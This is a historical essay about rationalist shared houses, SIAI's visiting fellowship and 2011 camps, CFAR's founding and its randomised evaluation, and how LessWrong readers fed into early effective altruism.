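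The idea of a shared house also spread directly from New York to Boston. Victoria Krakovna, who later became an AI safety researcher, attended a rationality minicamp and then went to Boston meetups every few weeks. When she visited Winterfell, she felt "ridiculously envious" of people who saw each other every day. She proposed a house at a Boston meetup, and by September 2013 she and other members had moved into a seven-bedroom apartment they called Citadel.

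The housemates held weekly sessions on goals, writing and habits, usually after a shared dinner. They also gave each other small gems as rewards for helping with a task or trying something new, because they thought poker chips would feel too much like money. Krakovna credited the house with getting her to write regularly and give talks at meetups, and listed only two drawbacks, too little reading and late nights. She had lived there for a few months when she wrote this, and warned that she was "somewhat overexcited and biased".

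Readers in London also wanted a house, and asked for advice in *Rationalist households* (2013). The replies are less romantic than Krakovna's account. One person with long experience of shared living warned that coordination gets hard above three people and that most quarrels are about cleaning. He recommended written agreements with a date for renegotiating them, regular house meetings and a paid cleaner. He wrote that friends tend to assume friendship will make everyone cooperate, and that some of his best arrangements had been with relative strangers. Another reader replied that a chore wheel could raise the limit to about twelve people, and that a house of three was often too dull to keep people at home.

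A former resident of Milvia House shared the spreadsheet the house had used to divide the rent. Each room's share depended on its floor area and on how many of its occupants used the common rooms. The residents could adjust the result, for instance to pay the person who collected the money. He thought every house needed someone in that role. The London plan seems to support his view, since it stalled when the reader who had proposed it went back to university in another city.

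### Friends and strangers

Anyone who reads the notice can attend a café meetup, but guests at a private house need an invitation. As more of the social life moved into private homes, access depended increasingly on whom people knew. EvelynM's visit was already an example of this. Benton House had partly avoided the problem by holding public meetups.

The clearest complaints are from later years. *The SF Bay Area* quotes a writer who summed up the theme of a Bay Area Solstice celebration as people arriving on "a promise of community" and finding only a few well-connected members whose time everyone wanted. In 2018 an organiser who welcomed newcomers to Berkeley wrote that most of the interesting conversations happened at private events she couldn't invite them to. She offered to meet newcomers first so she could vouch for them, but they rarely accepted. By then several hundred people lived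 nearby, and the problem may have been much milder when the whole circle could fit into one Starbucks.

Closed households carried a more serious risk. Brennan contrasts Benton House with three groups that did harm: Leverage Research, an independent research organisation; Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival; and the Zizians, a loose group linked to six violent deaths. Leverage was already part of this scene in 2013, when the first international effective altruism summit took place at its live-in headquarters in Oakland, according to *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025).

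Brennan argues that groups stay healthy when their work meets some outside test, such as whether a program runs, and go wrong when members spend their days in long, tense conversations about psychology and each other. One interviewee from a troubled group recalled ten-hour discussions about what it meant to eat the last chip. At Leverage, teams with practical projects, including one that developed a cryptocurrency, tended to do better than those that spent hours examining one another's minds. Brennan does not think vulnerable members are a sufficient explanation, because Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House and believed that the future depended on his getting out of bed. The house helped him learn skills and recover, although he now thinks nobody could live that intensely forever.

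The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Brennan interviewed ten people connected with various groups, along with some who knew the early community. Brennan is a rationalist and was close to several of them, which probably made people more candid but also affected who was interviewed. Brennan chose the groups knowing how they had turned out. Long conversations could also be a result of a group falling apart, since its members then have more reason to talk about it all night. And Brennan says that most inward-looking groups are harmless, so long conversations can't be the whole cause.

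Brennan also advises people to keep work, housing and therapy separate. Benton House combined work and housing, since the same institute housed and fed the fellows and gave them a cause. But most fellows left within three months, and any LessWrong reader could come to the parties. Leverage's researchers lived, worked and socialised together for far longer, and some found themselves helpless when they left.

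## Did these circles supply staff to SIAI, CFAR and effective altruism?

SIAI paid for Benton House partly to find people who would work on its problems or fund others to do so. Fifteen LessWrong readers lived there in the summer of 2009, and afterwards SIAI took fellows all year round. It covered room, board and, if necessary, flights, but at first offered no stipend. Readers applied by emailing a CV and a few sentences about their reasons. Salamon had found that capable people held back because they doubted they were good enough, and she asked them to let SIAI decide. Two people who replied to her first call for applicants had attended a similar summer programme in 2008, before LessWrong began.

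Many fellows went back to their own lives. A software developer from Sweden spent a five-week holiday helping with papers and the Singularity Summit's website. Another visitor stayed for two weeks and said he was now "in the network", but he planned to succeed in his own field and donate some of his earnings. One reader asked why an institute with such an ambitious goal was recruiting from a mostly amateur pool like LessWrong when it could approach people at Google, Intel or IBM.

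### What the fellowship cost

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had a related worry when he interviewed Murray and others at SIAI in February 2011. By his notes, the fellowship cost about $15,000 a month and SIAI spent about $500,000 a year in total. A full year at that rate would have cost $180,000, over a third of the budget and more than twice Yudkowsky's salary of $80,000. (The notes are inconsistent about whether ordinary fellows received $1,500 a month by then or only room and board.)

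SIAI told Karnofsky that the fellowship had "almost paid for itself" in donations. SIAI had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. To bring in $180,000, the fellowship would have had to account for 40% to 72% of the rest. The claim is more plausible if the programme cost less in its first year, or if SIAI counted gifts from people who would have given anyway.

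Karnofsky accepted much of SIAI's argument about AI but had doubts about its team. He saw little success at things that many people attempt but few achieve, no patents or commercial products, and publications only in philosophy, which he thought might not be relevant. He reasoned that if SIAI's people really were unusually rational, they should be able to do something outsiders would find impressive.

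SIAI answered that it had impressive supporters, including Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to SIAI's ideas and had found none. SIAI said that its list of achievements was short partly because it had changed direction, as when Yudkowsky abandoned a programming language he was designing, and that its researchers were now trying to publish in academic journals. It was less keen on commercial inventions because they might help somebody else build an unsafe AI. Karnofsky suggested working on something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation. SIAI disagreed, but thought it fair for an outsider to wait for results.

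The fellowship could do little to settle this. Karnofsky wanted evidence that would convince people with no attachment to SIAI's ideas, and the fellows had come because of those ideas.

### From first contact to job

Karnofsky's notes also include a rough payroll for SIAI. It had four full-time employees: Yudkowsky, Vassar, Salamon and Amy Willey, the chief operating officer. Murray and two researchers, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk, received room, board and $1,500 a month. Of these seven people, only Murray clearly went from a local meetup to a job. Yudkowsky had helped to found SIAI, and Vassar was already its president when he toured the meetups in 2009. Salamon had worked there since 2008, according to *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, so she joined before LessWrong opened. Rayhawk was travelling with her when she proposed the Santa Barbara meetup, so he already knew SIAI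 people. It is unclear how de Blanc and Willey came to SIAI.

Within a year of leaving the New York group for SIAI, Murray was running the fellowship, and in March 2011 he announced the summer course that would replace it. Running a meetup is good practice for running a house full of volunteers, and SIAI could see how he had done in New York.

Mike Blume found Yudkowsky's essays through Reddit, which was mentioned in a web comic his roommate had recommended. He still considered himself a Christian, and he told xuenay that the essays made very uncomfortable reading. By the time he met Salamon at the Santa Barbara meetup, he was one of LessWrong's more highly rated writers, so he had been persuaded mostly by what he read on the website, and the meetup gave Salamon the chance to recruit him. He later looked for software work outside SIAI. An entry on the EA Forum (2020), a discussion site for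 effective altruists, lists him on CFAR's board of directors, but only in versions from the first half of 2022. He may have joined the board long after his fellowship, and a director isn't necessarily an employee.

Two other people from the house later worked for SIAI in some form. In 2010 Blume was handing over part of his technical work to Louie Helm, and by May 2012 Helm was writing SIAI's progress reports. Kaj Sotala, a fellow in 2010, wrote SIAI's booklet for meetup organisers in 2012.

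Luke Muehlhauser rose furthest, and his writing seems to have mattered more than any meetup. He wrote prolifically on LessWrong before teaching at SIAI's first minicamp in May 2011. That August, Salamon wrote that SIAI could not have held the camp without him and asked readers for donations to help keep him. He had just joined the full-time staff, and by the following year he was leading the institute. Working with him in person gave Salamon a better idea of his abilities than his posts could, but she would probably not have asked him to teach without them. Divia Melwani taught at the same camp, but the announcement gives only her name, so how she came to SIAI is unclear.

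### The camps of 2011

Rationality Boot Camp, the summer course that replaced the fellowship, had only ten places. SIAI's rental of a building for it included a free week at the start, which Salamon used for a shorter course. In *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011), she invited LessWrong readers to Berkeley from 28 May to 4 June, with room, board and tuition at SIAI's expense. SIAI received 112 applications and admitted 25 people.

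The camp was to have eight three-hour sessions on rationality, five on social skills and three on existential risk. Participants could also book individual meetings about their careers, starting a meetup, or joining research on existential risk. Salamon said openly that SIAI was holding the camp because it needed more capable people who could do that research, pay for it or use their influence. One commenter expected anybody who benefited from the camp to be far more likely to donate for the rest of their life. Another was uncomfortable with holding a camp to raise money.

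On the last day of the camp, participants rated how glad they were to have come, and the median was 10 out of 10. The median was 7.5 for whether their lives would go significantly differently and 7 for whether their beliefs had become more rational. Some later credited the camp with better clothes, more confidence with strangers or a more productive working day. One had sold a company and said that decision-making methods from the camp had led to the sale.

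LessWrong readers were skeptical. One suspected that participants had mistaken being with awesome people for becoming awesome themselves, in which case the benefit would end when they parted. A former Visiting Fellow had also gone home expecting a changed life, but most of the effects had faded within months. Another reader wanted evidence that a Christian retreat could not have produced just as easily. These are good objections, because an exit survey measures how people feel at the end of an exciting week with new friends.

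SIAI had planned a better test. Before the camp, participants and a comparison group filled in a long survey about income, happiness, anxiety and relationships, and both groups were to repeat it a year later. The comparison group consisted of applicants who had passed the first round of selection but not the last. Salamon's team had discussed choosing participants at random but preferred to admit the people it most wanted. A critic pointed out that if the participants did better over the following year, SIAI might only have shown that it could spot people who were going to do well. Salamon agreed that the groups differed, but hoped to learn something from the applicants who had narrowly missed a place.

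The follow-up survey of minicamp participants seems never to have appeared. In the spring of 2012 Yudkowsky told readers that a minicamp participant had volunteered to run it, then corrected himself, saying the volunteer was from the boot camp and would survey that group instead. SIAI was waiting to hire an assistant for the minicamp survey. One participant had talked to almost all the others over Skype and reported good results, but these were conversations with a friend and can't replace a comparison.

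John Faben's blog post *The first four days* (2011) is a less enthusiastic account of the boot camp. Murray taught meditation, and Muehlhauser had people stare into each other's eyes for 15 minutes. For rejection therapy, Faben asked strangers to swap T-shirts and went into at least three ice cream shops to ask for free ice cream. He enjoyed this but doubted it was useful, and he disliked that others had practised by asking people in the street for money. He found an exercise on giving the real reasons for one's beliefs more illuminating. He was happy to be living with ten bright, interesting people, but wasn't convinced the lessons would teach him much.

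Salamon replied that he might learn more by trying the exercises wholeheartedly first and judging them afterwards. She also wrote that SIAI was running the boot camp mostly to learn how to run such programmes. Faben was writing four days into a course that lasted all summer, so he may have changed his mind, but Yudkowsky also considered the boot camp less successful than the minicamp. One participant thought the house had become too crowded and that the course's length had attracted younger people with less going on in their lives. Another had started a company with fellow participants and closed it within a couple of months, but the camp still led to a career outside SIAI, and less than a year later this participant was working on the video game *SimCity*.

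### CFAR

SIAI soon decided that a separate organisation should do the teaching. The legal papers for what became CFAR, then named the Feynman Foundation, date from 18 July 2011, while the boot camp was still running. SIAI's strategic plan that August included encouraging a new organisation to teach rationality, according to the answers in *Was CFAR always intended to be a distinct organization* (2019). An early staff member recalled there that independence was already the plan when they arrived in early 2012. Organisers tried out names such as Rationality Group and Center for Modern Rationality, then settled on the Center for Applied Rationality that spring and registered it in July.

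CFAR usually gives 2012 as its founding date and names Salamon, Julia Galef, Andrew Critch and Michael Smith, who also goes by Valentine, as its founders. Salamon came from SIAI's staff. Galef had moved from New York, which had a successful meetup, but that doesn't show that she came to CFAR through it. How Smith and Critch became involved is harder to trace.

The camps were meant to help with hiring. When Salamon advertised three minicamps for May, June and July 2012, she wrote that the new organisation was looking for teachers and curriculum designers and hoped to find some among the participants. The application form had a box for people interested in working for the organisation. At least one participant in the 2011 minicamp, who had also taught a few sessions there, volunteered to teach at the next ones.

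These camps were no longer free. They cost $650 for three days and $1,500 for eight, but the fees did not cover the expense, because about five people worked full-time for more than a month to prepare each camp. Salamon, Galef and Smith were each earning $3,000 a month. Staff at that pay needed to care about the work, so a camp full of enthusiastic LessWrong readers was a sensible place to recruit.

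CFAR also ran the fairer test that SIAI had put off. It decided admission to the 2012 camps at random for some applicants, then compared 15 people who got in with 17 who did not. A year later, income, happiness and exercise had not visibly improved. With so few people, only a very large effect on income would have shown up, and CFAR had expected most of its many questions to show no effect. A 2016 press report described a CFAR trial of 50 participants with more favourable results, in which those who attended became less neurotic and more confident of their own abilities. The null results from 2012 are still a reason to discount the glowing exit ratings of 2011. They don't affect the camps' value for recruitment, since CFAR could find good teachers there even if participants' incomes stayed the same.

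### Readers of effective altruism, and its founders

Effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, drew many of its early followers from LessWrong. In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, Hurford, Reese and colleagues analysed answers from 813 people who identified with the movement. Of these, 255 (31%) had first heard of it from LessWrong. Friends were the second most common source, with 119, followed by Giving What We Can, an Oxford organisation whose members pledge part of their income, with 82. Only three people named CFAR.

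The survey almost certainly exaggerates LessWrong's share, because LessWrong advertised it on its main page while Giving What We Can did not email it to members. One critic would not have been surprised if the survey had over-represented LessWrong readers by as little as 5–10% or by a factor of three. At a factor of three, the proportion who first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong falls from 34% of those who answered the question to about 15%, which is still a large contribution from one website. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 How EAs get involved* puts the figure at 9.6% in 2019, behind personal contact at 14%, but many people had joined since 2014, so this doesn't tell us the correct figure for that year.

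LessWrong's 2013 survey found 468 effective altruists. At the time, Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, an Oxford organisation that gives career advice, estimated that there were between one and two thousand in the world. On that estimate, LessWrong readers made up at least 23% of the movement, but this percentage is less reliable than the count because it assumes that Todd and the respondents meant roughly the same thing by the term.

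Most of these people were readers with few contacts in the movement. Hurford and colleagues found that 63% of those who reached their survey through LessWrong had at most five friends who were effective altruists. When respondents chose what had drawn them further into the movement, 316 picked LessWrong and 97 picked a local group of any kind. The figure for local groups may be too low, because people who know the movement only through such a group are harder to reach with an online survey. Even so, LessWrong seems to have influenced people mostly online.

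The main effective altruism organisations began outside these circles. GiveWell was started in 2007 by people in finance who couldn't find good information about charities, according to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*. The philosopher Toby Ord was writing about giving away much of his income in September 2007, and launched Giving What We Can with William MacAskill and Bernadette Young in November 2009. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours in February 2011. Later that year, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, both based in Oxford, set up a shared charity, and 17 members voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism.

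Oxford had some links to the internet circles around SIAI. Ord and MacAskill had been active on Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians, as had Carl Shulman, who worked with Salamon on SIAI's academic papers. But the founders knew each other through philosophy and Oxford, and it is hard to find anyone who went from a LessWrong meetup or shared house to a job at GiveWell or the Oxford organisations in these years.

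Many of these people met in the summer of 2013 at the first Effective Altruism Summit, which Leverage organised. CFAR's staff taught some of their usual classes there, according to CFAR's *Helping Effective Altruists Be Even More Effective*. Leverage's director, Geoff Anders, had attended CFAR's camp in July 2012, and he invited CFAR to the summit because he considered its training the best in the world. He had been connected to this circle before the camp, since Leverage had lent the New York group a house in February 2012.

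Holly Morgan's *Effective Altruism Summit* describes sharing a house with 75 other effective altruists and sleeping in a second one down the road. Eight organisations introduced themselves on the first day. Three were from the Bay Area circle (CFAR, Leverage and SIAI, by then called MIRI) and two were from Oxford (Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours). Morgan had helped to build Giving What We Can as a philosophy student at Oxford. Karnofsky, who had doubted two years earlier that SIAI had the right team, was one of the main speakers.

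The summit brought together organisations that already had staff, and it probably made later moves between them easier. The following year, *Effective Altruism Summit 2014* (2014) invited LessWrong readers to the next summit on the grounds that rationality and existential risk were "more than ever" part of the movement.
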